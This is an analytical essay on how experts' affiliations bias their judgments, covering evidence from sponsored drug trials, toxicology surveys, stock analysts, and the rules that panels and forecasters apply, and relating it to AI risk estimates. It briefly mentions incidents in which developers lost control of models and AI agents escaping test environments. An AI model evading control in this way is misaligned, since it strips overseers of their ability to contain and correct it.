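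Assigning patients at random, hiding the treatment from doctors and patients, and following nearly everyone to the end are supposed to limit how much a sponsor can influence a trial's result. Physicians who followed this reasoning would have applied a smaller penalty to the trials with these protections than to those without them.

They may have had good reasons not to, since a summary cannot show whether the company left other trials unpublished or picked a weak rival drug for comparison. The experiment shows that rigour didn't reduce the penalty, but observational studies of sponsorship would have to settle how large the penalty should have been.

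People in the coin experiment corrected too little for advice they could not check. The physicians had a description of the methods but applied the same penalty to rigorous trials as to weaker ones. The same listener could easily make both errors. Suppose an outside evaluator has confirmed a lab's test result, and an employee of the lab then puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. A sceptical legislator might dismiss the test result because it came from a lab, and still give the 10% estimate too much weight. Telling this legislator to be more sceptical of labs would help with the second error but worsen the first.

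### How far the results apply to AI experts

Participants in these experiments always knew which answer their side wanted. Advocates for stricter AI rules are in a similar position, because a higher risk estimate usually helps their case. A lab has no such obvious preference about estimates of extinction risk, since high and low ones can each serve its interests. The results therefore imply that advocates will lean towards higher estimates, but give no clear prediction for lab staff.

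The lab's preferred answer is much clearer on other questions, such as whether its safeguards are adequate, whether it behaves more responsibly than its rivals, or whether it should keep building. An employee judging these questions is in a similar position to an auditor judging a client's accounts. So is an academic who evaluates a lab in return for data or funding, or an advocate who reports on whether a campaign has worked.

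An expert's job may also matter more than their employer. At the same lab, a safety researcher may be assigned to find dangers while a colleague is assigned to get a product ready to sell. These would count as different roles in the courtroom experiments, but a survey that recorded only the company would group the two people together.

Estimates of unprecedented events probably leave more room for bias than the tasks in the experiments did. The jar contained a definite amount of money, and the judge in the motorcycle case had already made an award, but nobody can look up the probability of extinction. Otzipka and Volbert cite McAuliff and Arter, who found that experts favoured their own side most when the evidence was ambiguous. The smaller effect on the Static-99 fits this finding. Role bias should therefore be smaller in forecasts of benchmark scores, which have definite answers, than in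 estimates of extinction. The small differences between sectors on the LEAP panel are consistent with that, though they don't show that its members were unbiased.

The experiments provide less evidence about how bias changes over the years. In one semester, Spamann assigned roles five days before the argument instead of minutes before it, and the gap between the sides was still about 30 points. An earlier study found a similar bias in law students who had typically spent over 30 hours on a case. Neither result suggests that the bias grows with time, but Spamann's does not rule out a large increase or decrease, and he did not assign the longer period at random.

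Years at a company could have effects that no classroom exercise can reproduce. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) offers a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A lab researcher who accepted a slightly weaker safety standard each year might never make a decision that felt like giving in. An advocate who used a slightly more alarming figure each year could change in the same way. But long experience can also correct people, since someone who has watched several safety measures fail may become harder to reassure, whoever pays them.

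A rough calculation shows how much these effects could matter if they did transfer. Suppose experts' risk estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, as in the earlier examples, and roles shift them by as many standard deviations as in the experiments. If the shift matched the largest effect on the forensic experts, someone who would say 10% in a neutral role would say about 5.5% when working for one side and 17% when working for the other. If it matched the effect on the auditors, the figures would be about 8% and 13%.

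The larger of these effects would separate the two sides' odds by a factor of 3.6, while the median odds at the existential-security summit were about six times those of AI researchers in general. If role bias is about as large among these experts as in the experiments, it could explain a substantial part of that difference, but probably not all of it. The rest would have to come from selection, knowledge or the wording of the questions.

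Experimenters could study how listeners react to AI warnings the way Kesselheim and colleagues studied physicians. They could show legislative staff one short warning and attribute it at random to a lab employee, a former employee, a campaigner or a professor. Half of each group would also read that an outside evaluator had repeated the tests behind the warning and got the same result. About 700 people would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in trust between any two speakers. Detecting whether the outside check reduced such a difference by 0.3 standard deviations would take roughly four times as many. The experimenters should also ask staff whether they think each speaker overstates or understates the risk, because two people who distrust a lab employee equally may want to adjust the estimate in opposite directions.

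## Evidence from medicine, chemical safety and stock analysis

Experiments with assigned roles last hours or days, while people may work for drug companies, chemical manufacturers or banks for decades. Researchers in those fields have compared affiliation with judgment across thousands of trials, survey answers and stock recommendations. They cannot rule out selection as easily as they could in an experiment, but their data come from actual careers with money at stake, and anyone can compare a stock recommendation with what investors later earned.

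### Sponsored drug trials

The largest body of evidence concerns who pays for medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), written for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed papers that compare company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with trials that had other sponsors. It combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

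If 50 out of 100 independent trials favour a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that 63 or 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would favour it, a shift of about 0.55 in log-odds. The ratio cannot hold at every success rate, because 1.27 times 80% is more than 100%. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92.1% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor, compared with 80.1% of those with mixed funding. The risk ratio is 1.15, but the odds ratio is 2.9. A reader who hears that industry funding nearly triples the odds may imagine a much wider gap than 80% to 92%.

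Companies may also get better results because they choose better drugs to test. Suppose a trial has a 60% chance of a favourable result if the drug works and a 15% chance if it doesn't, whoever pays for it. If half the drugs in independent trials work, 37.5% of those trials will be favourable. If about 72% of the drugs companies tested worked, their trials would be favourable 1.27 times as often, even without bias.

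The same ratio can therefore justify very different discounts. The table shows how much lower a reader should put the odds that a drug works after a favourable sponsored trial than after an equally favourable independent one.

| What produces the ratio of 1.27 | Cut in the odds that the drug works |
|---|---|
| Companies test better drugs, and their trials are unbiased | None |
| Sponsorship makes favourable results likelier for all drugs | About a quarter |
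| Sponsorship makes favourable results likelier only for useless drugs | More than half |

The physicians in Kesselheim's experiment roughly halved their odds of prescribing a drug when industry had funded its trial, a discount near the large end of this range.

Lundh and colleagues found that, in six of the papers, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). The choice of drugs does not easily explain this gap, because a better drug should improve both the results and the conclusions. The gap suggests that some sponsored researchers interpreted their findings favourably, though the evidence is modest because the interval almost reaches 1. Readers can also protect themselves from this kind of bias by reading the results and ignoring the conclusions.

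Lundh and colleagues add that standard checks of trial quality cannot explain the industry bias they found. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers have no validated way to detect such "subtle but systematic biases", and asked for assessment tools that take funding into account. This partly justifies the physicians in discounting rigorous industry-funded trials as heavily as weak ones.

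### Experts with ties to companies

Estimates of AI risk are closer to expert opinions than to clinical trials. In *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) examined whether experts with financial ties to companies recommend drugs and devices more often. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* reports that, across 21 studies, documents whose authors had such ties were 1.26 times as likely to be favourable (interval 1.09 to 1.44). At that ratio, if 40 out of 100 documents by authors without ties recommended a drug, about 50 out of 100 by authors with ties would.

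The ratio for guidelines alone was also 1.26, but *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives its interval as 0.93 to 1.69, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues warn that other differences between the experts could explain the association. For example, a doctor who already believes in a drug may be more willing to advise its maker. Nejstgaard and colleagues are also uncertain whether non-financial conflicts affect recommendations. AI advocates and academics have many non-financial interests, so the medical evidence provides no reliable figure for correcting their estimates.

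Undisclosed ties can make the measured effect too small. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. If a third of the experts counted as independent in a comparison had undisclosed ties, a true ratio of 1.45 would appear as 1.26.

The number of companies an expert is tied to may matter too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared those votes with members' financial interests. Members with ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its drug, but members who also had ties to its competitors were not. These members' opposing interests may have cancelled out, or companies may compete to hire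 the most independent-minded experts.

An academic who advises three AI labs might likewise compare their safeguards fairly. But all three labs benefit if the public thinks AI is safe enough to use, so these ties would not cancel out in a judgment about the whole industry.

Advocates can have company ties as well. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied how often these representatives were active in groups that took drug company money. They say the FDA has paid less attention to such ties than to its scientists' ties.

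### Toxicologists and nuclear scientists

Surveys of toxicologists and nuclear scientists are the closest precedents for AI risk because these experts judge how dangerous something is. In an influential study published in 1992, Nancy Kraus, Torbjorn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. They found that toxicologists in industry considered chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic summarize the study in *Intuitive Toxicology*. Slovic's team then repeated the survey in Canada (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, *Intuitive Toxicology II*) and Britain (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*).

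The clearest difference was in the share of toxicologists who agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, people can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. The table gives the figures.

| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

The gap between industry and universities was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Either the Canadian or the British gap, taken alone, could be due to chance, but industry staff were the least likely to agree in all three countries. If these answers reflect an underlying scale of concern, the gaps are about 0.74, 0.41 and 0.26 standard deviations.

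In Britain, 52% of toxicologists in industry also agreed that, in general, an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37% of academics. When the question was specifically about evidence of cancer, only 30% of those in industry agreed, compared with 39% of academics. Industry toxicologists therefore trusted animal tests more than academics did in general, but less when the results counted against a chemical.

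An incentive effect would produce this pattern, but agreement also fell among British government staff, from 50% to 35%, and they did not sell chemicals. The drop also has a scientific reason, since 86% of the British toxicologists thought that animal studies overestimate human cancer risks because some effects occur only at high doses. In Canada, industry staff had more experience testing products and working with humans, so they may have had better reasons to doubt what animal tests predict.

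Other answers suggest that industry may attract people who worry less about risk. British academics were much more likely than industry staff to rate alcohol and suntanning as moderate or high risks, and a chemical company has little to gain from its toxicologists' opinion of suntanning. Gender also plays a part, because women saw more risk than men and made up 38% of the British academics but only 23% of industry staff. If women were 15 percentage points more likely than men to agree with the statement about cancer, the difference in gender mix would account for about two of the ten points between the groups.

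Slovic and colleagues conclude that affiliation effects exist but that their surveys cannot separate the causes. Everyone answered only once, after choosing an employer.

Toxicologists in general also disagreed a great deal with one another. An expert panel in the US government's National Toxicology Program had assessed four animal studies of one chemical. Given the results of those studies, only eight of the 312 British respondents matched the panel on all four. The surveys cannot show whether industry or academic toxicologists were closer to the truth about human cancer.

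*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste. Those in universities and in state or local government tended to see more risk than business consultants, federal employees and staff of private research laboratories. This held independently of their field, although life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers. The differences were statistically significant, but in a sample of this size they could still be small. With 500 people in each of two groups, a gap of about six percentage points would be statistically significant.

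Government toxicologists mostly agreed with academics, but federal scientists' views on nuclear waste were closer to those of consultants and private laboratories. The federal government produced and managed nuclear waste, so some of its scientists were judging their employer's work. They may also have known more about it. A survey that put all public employees in one neutral category would have hidden this difference.

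Differences between communities were much larger. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same sample of scientists, all from Colorado and New Mexico, along with members of business associations and of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Among the scientists, 25% said permanent storage of nuclear waste posed "extreme" risk or "a lot of risk", compared with 35% of the business members, 56% of the general public and 69% of the Sierra Club members.

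The business members were therefore more worried than the scientists, although one might expect them to favour industry more. Sandia National Laboratories, which did nuclear work for the federal government, paid for the survey. The results resemble those for AI, where people who attend events about existential risk differ from other researchers far more than industry researchers appear to differ from academics.

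### Stock analysts and their clients

Banks employ analysts who advise investors to buy, hold or sell shares. A bank may also be an *underwriter*, which manages a company's sale of new shares for a fee. An analyst at that bank has a reason to praise the company, but may also know it better than outsiders because the bank examined it before the sale. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack tested whether the bias or the knowledge mattered more.

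*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, by Michaely and Womack, examines 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Underwriters had to stay silent about a company's value for 25 days after the offering. In the following month, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. The shares they recommended had typically fallen in the 30 days before the recommendation, while those other analysts recommended had risen.

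Over the two years after the sale, shares that underwriters recommended underperformed those that other analysts recommended by more than 50 percentage points, after adjusting for company size. Some of this gap opened before the recommendations, so the returns of investors who followed them would not have differed by the full amount.

At 12 of the 14 brokerage firms that Michaely and Womack compared, recommendations of clients whose share sales the firm underwrote did worse than its recommendations of other companies. If underwriting made no difference, a split at least this uneven in that direction would occur less than 1% of the time. Because the comparison is within each firm, it would not be explained by underwriters employing worse analysts. On average, the analysts' inside information was therefore not enough to make up for their bias.

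*Conflict or Credibility* defends the conflicted analysts by arguing that their reports gave investors good news from inside companies that could not easily publish it themselves because of the legal risk. This may have been true of some reports, but it is hard to reconcile with the poor average returns.

Investors partly allowed for underwriters' conflict of interest. On the day of a "buy" recommendation, share prices rose 2.7% if it came from an underwriter and 4.4% if it came from someone else. Michaely and Womack conclude from later returns that this discount of about two fifths was too small.

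*Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) examined which investors discounted analysts' recommendations. It used the size of trades on the New York Stock Exchange between 1993 and 2002 to separate institutions, which make large trades, from individuals, who make small ones. Only 4.5% of all recommendations were negative, so a sensible reader would interpret each one as less favourable than it sounded.

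Large investors discounted stock analysts' recommendations. They sold after "hold", did not react to "buy", and bought only after a "strong buy" from an analyst whose bank had not underwritten the company's shares. Small investors bought after "buy", did nothing after "hold", and trusted analysts equally whether or not their banks had underwritten the shares. Portfolios that took the recommendations at face value lost money, and lost more when the analysts had underwriting ties. The published version, *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (2007), reports the same contrast between large and small traders.

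Small investors may not have known which analysts had ties, since finding out takes time. But they also failed to allow for analysts' general optimism, and they paid no special attention to analysts at firms that never did any underwriting, who were the least biased. Analysts with ties gave more inflated recommendations when more rivals covered the same company, so competition did not solve the problem either.

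Stock analysis is the clearest case in which discounting by affiliation worked. Large investors knew which way analysts leaned and could learn how far to adjust from the returns on thousands of recommendations.

The returns still do not show why the analysts were biased. A bank may underwrite a company because its analysts sincerely like it, which would be selection. *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) tested this by comparing analysts' stock recommendations with the same analysts' earnings forecasts. A company's managers often want a low forecast just before they announce results, so that they can beat it. A sincere optimist and an analyst who wants to please the managers should both give a favourable recommendation, but the optimist should forecast high earnings and the other low earnings.

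Among analysts with underwriting ties, those who gave the most favourable recommendations also gave the lowest forecasts. Sincere optimism cannot explain this pattern, so part of their bias was in what they reported rather than what they believed. Analysts without ties showed no such pattern overall, although between 44% and 76% of them, depending on the measure, still appeared to distort their advice deliberately. The same individuals tended to do so year after year.

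### Bias in a good cause, and the cost of suspicion

Most of this research looks for bias that helps companies. Cope and Allison (2010), in *White hat bias*, instead describe bias that distorts information for purposes people see as righteous, with examples from obesity research. They looked at how later papers cited two studies of sugary drinks. More than two thirds of those papers exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on such drinks reduces weight, according to the American Beverage Association's *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*. The association represents drinks companies, so the finding suits its members, but anyone can check it by reading the papers.

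Research on drinks also has a strong industry bias. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies with only industry funding reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others. If funding had made no difference, the chance of all seven being among those 19 would have been less than 1%.

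One finding concerns the results of studies, and the other concerns how people cite them. But a reader who distrusted only the companies would still have overestimated the strength of the evidence against sugary drinks. Someone who discounts AI labs but accepts every advocate's summary of a safety test could make the same mistake.

Suspicion of industry can also affect which experts serve on committees. *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* says that academics who work with food companies risk stigma, accusations of bias and exclusion from expert committees. Its explanation of how this affects research is, by its own account, guesswork. If the penalties do deter people, a committee without industry ties will tend to have fewer members who think well of the industry's products, and any consensus it reaches will partly reflect who was willing to serve.

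Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist, argued more broadly against such suspicion in three 2015 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. She wrote that the medical profession had come to treat industry ties as a moral failing without weighing the benefits of working with companies, and that the stigma could drive out people with valuable expertise. Three former senior editors of the journal, Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, replied in *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (2015). They pointed out that judges are expected to withdraw from cases in which they have a financial stake, because it can influence them unconsciously and nobody else can easily tell whether it has. They saw no reason to hold doctors to a lower standard.

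How much an expert's ties should matter depends partly on the expert's task. A medical journal that wants a review of published trials can often find a competent author without industry ties, so it loses little by excluding those who have them. Rosenbaum's concern about lost expertise applies more strongly to an AI lab's unreleased models, because few outsiders have seen them. The comparison with judges supports keeping a lab employee from deciding whether the lab's model is safe, but it doesn't support refusing to hear what the employee saw, since courts regularly hear witnesses who have a stake in the case.

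### What carries over to AI

In all these fields, people broadly agree on which answer the industry would prefer. A drug company wants its drug to look effective, a chemical company wants its products to look harmless, and an underwriter wants its client's shares to look attractive. There is no such agreement about which extinction estimates AI labs would prefer, so an aggregator could not simply copy the large investors.

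The medical evidence applies more directly to a lab's claims about its own safeguards. A company's safety report on a new model resembles a sponsored drug trial, because the company wants a particular result and chooses how to test the model. Researchers could compare company tests with outside tests of the same models and count how often each finds a serious problem. Until someone does this for many models, the medical ratios of about 1.3 show only that such a bias is plausible, not how large it is for AI.

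Expert judgments in medicine and finance can be checked against outcomes. Later trials can show that a drug does not work, and two years of returns can show that a stock recommendation was bad. Forecasts of AI capabilities have a similar track record, but estimates of extinction risk have none. The toxicology and nuclear surveys are more like the extinction estimates. They compared experts' judgments with one another, not with deaths or illnesses, so they found differences but did not show who was right.

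Those surveys give a rough idea of how large a gap between employers might be. Suppose AI experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, as in the earlier examples, and industry staff are less worried than academics by as many standard deviations as industry toxicologists were. If the typical academic said 10%, the typical industry researcher would say 7% with the British gap and 3.5% with the American one. AI Impacts' 2023 survey would probably have detected a gap as large as the American one, but could easily have missed one the size of the British gap.

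Malmendier and Shanthikumar's comparison of two statements could also work for AI, because it does not require knowing the true risk. A researcher would need questions on which the same interest favours opposite answers for different audiences. A lab might want customers to believe that its new model can do an engineer's work unsupervised, and regulators to believe that the model is too unreliable to carry out a cyberattack alone. An advocacy group might want donors to believe that its campaign has made AI safer, and legislators to believe that the danger has never been greater. Academics might call a risk grave in a grant application and manageable in a project with a company. Both statements in a pair could be true, so a single apparent contradiction would prove little. But if one group's statements changed with the audience much more often than the others', that would be evidence of a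 reporting filter, and the changes would show which way the group leaned with each audience.

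## Rules that panels, forecasters and funders use

Institutions need expert advice before anyone has measured how much an expert's employer distorts it. Medical journals, cancer researchers and regulators have written rules for experts with conflicts of interest, and AI panels have begun to adopt similar ones. If a rule has lasted for years, that suggests experts will accept it and institutions can fill their panels under it, though it may do nothing to improve accuracy.

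### Medicine and public health

The mildest rule is the disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which many medical journals use. Authors name everyone who supported the work, with no time limit, and list related grants, consulting fees, patents, shares and similar interests from the past 36 months, including unpaid leadership posts in advocacy groups. A researcher who left an AI lab four years ago could therefore omit the job but would have to list any shares they still held.

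A disclosure form alerts readers that an expert's affiliation may have influenced their judgment, but readers can't tell from it whether the expert already held that view before joining the institution. They also have to decide for themselves how much to discount the judgment, and participants in the experiment with jars of coins discounted too little.

In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine set a stricter standard for panels that write treatment guidelines. Where possible, no member should have a conflict of interest. The institute accepted that some panels need members with conflicts, such as specialists who earn much of their income from the treatment under review. It allowed them to make up a minority of the panel but not to chair it. Members should also sell investments that the guideline could affect, and the guideline's funders should have no part in writing it.

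Selling the shares removes one incentive, and limiting the number of members with conflicts reduces their combined influence. Neither rule corrects for selection, because a surgeon who sells shares in a device company still believes in surgery. The limit is also weaker than it looks, because if seven of a panel's 15 members have conflicts and vote together, they need only one more vote to win.

Working groups at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, evaluate how strong the evidence is that a substance causes cancer. An expert who has important knowledge but also a conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussions and may write background text, such as a description of how industry uses a chemical. They may not chair a meeting, draft text about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation.

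IARC also applies the rule to advocates. When it assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, Christopher Portier attended as an invited specialist because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group.

This rule works because experts supply both facts and opinions, and other people can check the facts. Suppose a manufacturer's toxicologist tells the group that workers at one factory began wearing respirators in 1985, so a study of that factory has overestimated their later exposure. The group can ask for the factory's records. Once it has them, members can use the information in their own votes, regardless of who raised the point. There is no similar way to check the toxicologist's opinion that the chemical is probably harmless, and counting that opinion would add any bias the job had produced.

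A panel therefore loses little by withholding an expert's vote when the expert can explain the reasons for an opinion, but it loses more when the opinion depends on years of experience that are hard to put into words. The expert can still choose which facts to mention and persuade people in the room, so the rule reduces the influence of a conflict of interest without ending it.

### Panels on AI

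The European Union bars AI company staff from its main panel of AI experts. The panel advises the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on the most capable models, and can alert it to serious risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* prohibits members from working for a provider of AI systems or models during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The panel's secretariat publishes these declarations.

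The bar does not mention shares or former employers. A member who held shares in a lab would have to declare them if they might appear to compromise the member's independence, but would not automatically lose the seat. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until 2024, now sits on the panel. An earlier draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers.

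*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that AI companies have spent years setting up think tanks and capturing academia, so the Commission could not manage the panel's conflicts of interest. If the council is right, a rule about employees and contractors misses much of the companies' influence. A rule that also excluded everyone whose university or think tank had taken company money might leave too few experts to fill the panel's 60 places, and would disqualify people for grants that went to their colleagues.

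By November 2026 the panel had its full 60 members, most of them academics, according to the European Commission. It had held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, a subject on which lab staff know more than most academics. The regulation gives the panel two ways to learn from company staff without giving them a vote. If at least three members ask, the chair can request a hearing with outside stakeholders, and the secretariat must publish who took part and its conclusions. A member in charge of a task can also ask the AI Office to obtain information from a company, but the request needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and the AI Office can refuse.

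The United Nations took a milder approach with its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests at nomination and afterwards. A June draft from the United Nations (2025) had only encouraged candidates to do so. The final text allows no more than two members from any one organisation but doesn't bar company employees. Four of the 40 hold their main jobs at big American technology firms, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

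Disclosure again serves as a label. The limit of two members per employer restricts the weight of any one employer's bias, but not the weight of biases that employers share. Twenty companies with two members each could fill the panel without breaking the rule, and so could 20 universities whose researchers had all trained with the same few people.

It is disputed whether the public is told about panel members' interests. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) says that the panel's July 2026 report named its donors but contained no declarations by individual members. The paper contrasts this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts members' forms in a searchable database. The UN's climate panel keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many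 Seats*, reports that the AI panel's candidates had their declarations assessed before nomination and agreed to withdraw from particular decisions where necessary. Both accounts can be true. A private check lets the UN act on a conflict of interest, but legislators reading the panel's report cannot adjust for it themselves.

Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report puts so much emphasis on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI, which some of the panel's best-known members study. They say they don't doubt these members' integrity, but they object that the report doesn't explain how the panel chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgment or simply who sits on the panel. They have interests of their own, since they study the social and ethical effects of AI, and Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended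 creating the panel.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. An expert can have such links without having worked for a lab. The duty to disclose is broad enough to cover them, but the limit on members per organisation does not address them, because two experts with the same donor can have different employers.

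The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which has expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses companies as reviewers. It lists 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but none of its writers is listed under a frontier lab. The writers had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' feedback where they thought it appropriate. The company reviewers' role is close to that of IARC's invited specialists, except that company reviewers comment on a draft and need not take part in the writers' discussions.

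Civil society groups also comment on the report without deciding what it says, but the separation between commenting and deciding is less strict for them. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, is among the reviewers and employs one of the report's chapter leads. The report's procedures let writers record dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). But readers can't tell from a finished chapter which sentences a company or campaign group asked for. The UN's climate panel deals with this by publishing reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

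### Forecasters who weight by group, by person or by record

Forecast aggregators rarely exclude anyone. LEAP, the monthly panel of AI forecasters, reports separate results for computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. This keeps every forecast and lets readers check for group bias. LEAP's results showed little sign of it, since only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20.

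LEAP also gives a median for all its experts. This counts each person equally, so each group's weight depends on how many of its members the organisers recruited. Policy specialists make up 35% of LEAP's 339 experts and industry staff 22%. Twenty people, or 6%, work for one of the five leading AI companies that LEAP names. Even if all 20 gave the lowest answers on the panel, the overall median would be the 47th percentile of everyone else's answers. A median therefore limits the influence of a small group, whether its members are extremely biased or know something important.

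Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions, regardless of their employer. Researchers have used it to estimate the consequences of nuclear accidents and the melting of ice sheets. An analyst first collects ten or more questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, every expert gives a middle value, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

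These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. Over many questions, the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst then measures how far each expert's results differ from this ideal:

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the ideal share of true answers in band i, and sᵢ is the actual share. A table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts D into a *calibration score*, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

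An expert could do well on calibration by always giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. The table compares two invented experts who answer 20 test questions. The confident expert gives narrower ranges and is assumed to have twice the other's information score.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
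|---|---|---|
| True answers in each band (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 2, 8, 6, 4 |
| D | 0.22 | 7.1 |
| Calibration score | 0.974 | 0.068 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.974 | 0.137 |
| Share of the total weight | 88% | 12% |

The true answer fell outside the confident expert's 90% range six times, when it should have been about twice. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst can choose the cut-off that would have made the combined forecast score best on the test questions. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

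Performance weighting is based on experts' answers to test questions, so lab employees get less weight if their jobs make them overconfident and more if inside information makes them accurate. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether selection, incentives or knowledge explains their answers. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of calibration and information, although equal weights were better on calibration alone.

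The method needs test questions that have known answers and resemble the question the analyst wants answered. Long-run AI risk lacks them because there are no past human extinctions to ask about. Questions about benchmark scores or revenue have answers, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction. Those questions are also too closely related to one another. If AI improves unexpectedly fast in one year, the true scores on a dozen benchmarks may all exceed most experts' upper estimates, and the formula would count one surprise as 12 separate mistakes.

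Weighting forecasters by past accuracy can also overrate lab staff. An employee who has already seen an unreleased model's score can report it without forecasting, so a good answer shows access rather than judgment. That answer might then earn the employee a large weight on a question about governments or the distant future, where access is of little use.

Questions about smaller dangers would test judgment about AI risk more directly. An analyst could ask how many times AI agents will escape test environments in the next year, or how often outside evaluators will find a serious flaw that a company's own tests missed. Experts who did well on these questions would deserve more weight when predicting the following year's incidents, but it is much less certain that they would be better at predicting extinction by 2100.

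### Funders, donors and evaluators

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. In 2017 it awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years and disclosed on its website that two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with its leader, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Disclosure did not remove these ties, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Funders can go further by having someone without such ties make the decision.

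Rules for staff do not cover the donors behind a foundation, such as Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor and the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, half of it in shares of one lab, and spends 5% of its assets each year. If the lab's value doubles, the annual budget rises from $500 million to $750 million. The foundation's grantees would therefore have a stake in the lab's success even if the donor promised never to take any money back.

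A grantee whose funder has a stake in an AI lab could be biased in either direction. It may avoid criticising the lab, or it may give a high estimate of the danger because its grant pays for work on that danger. The funder could disclose the conflict by listing its holdings beside each grant, and an aggregator could record an expert's main funder as well as their employer.

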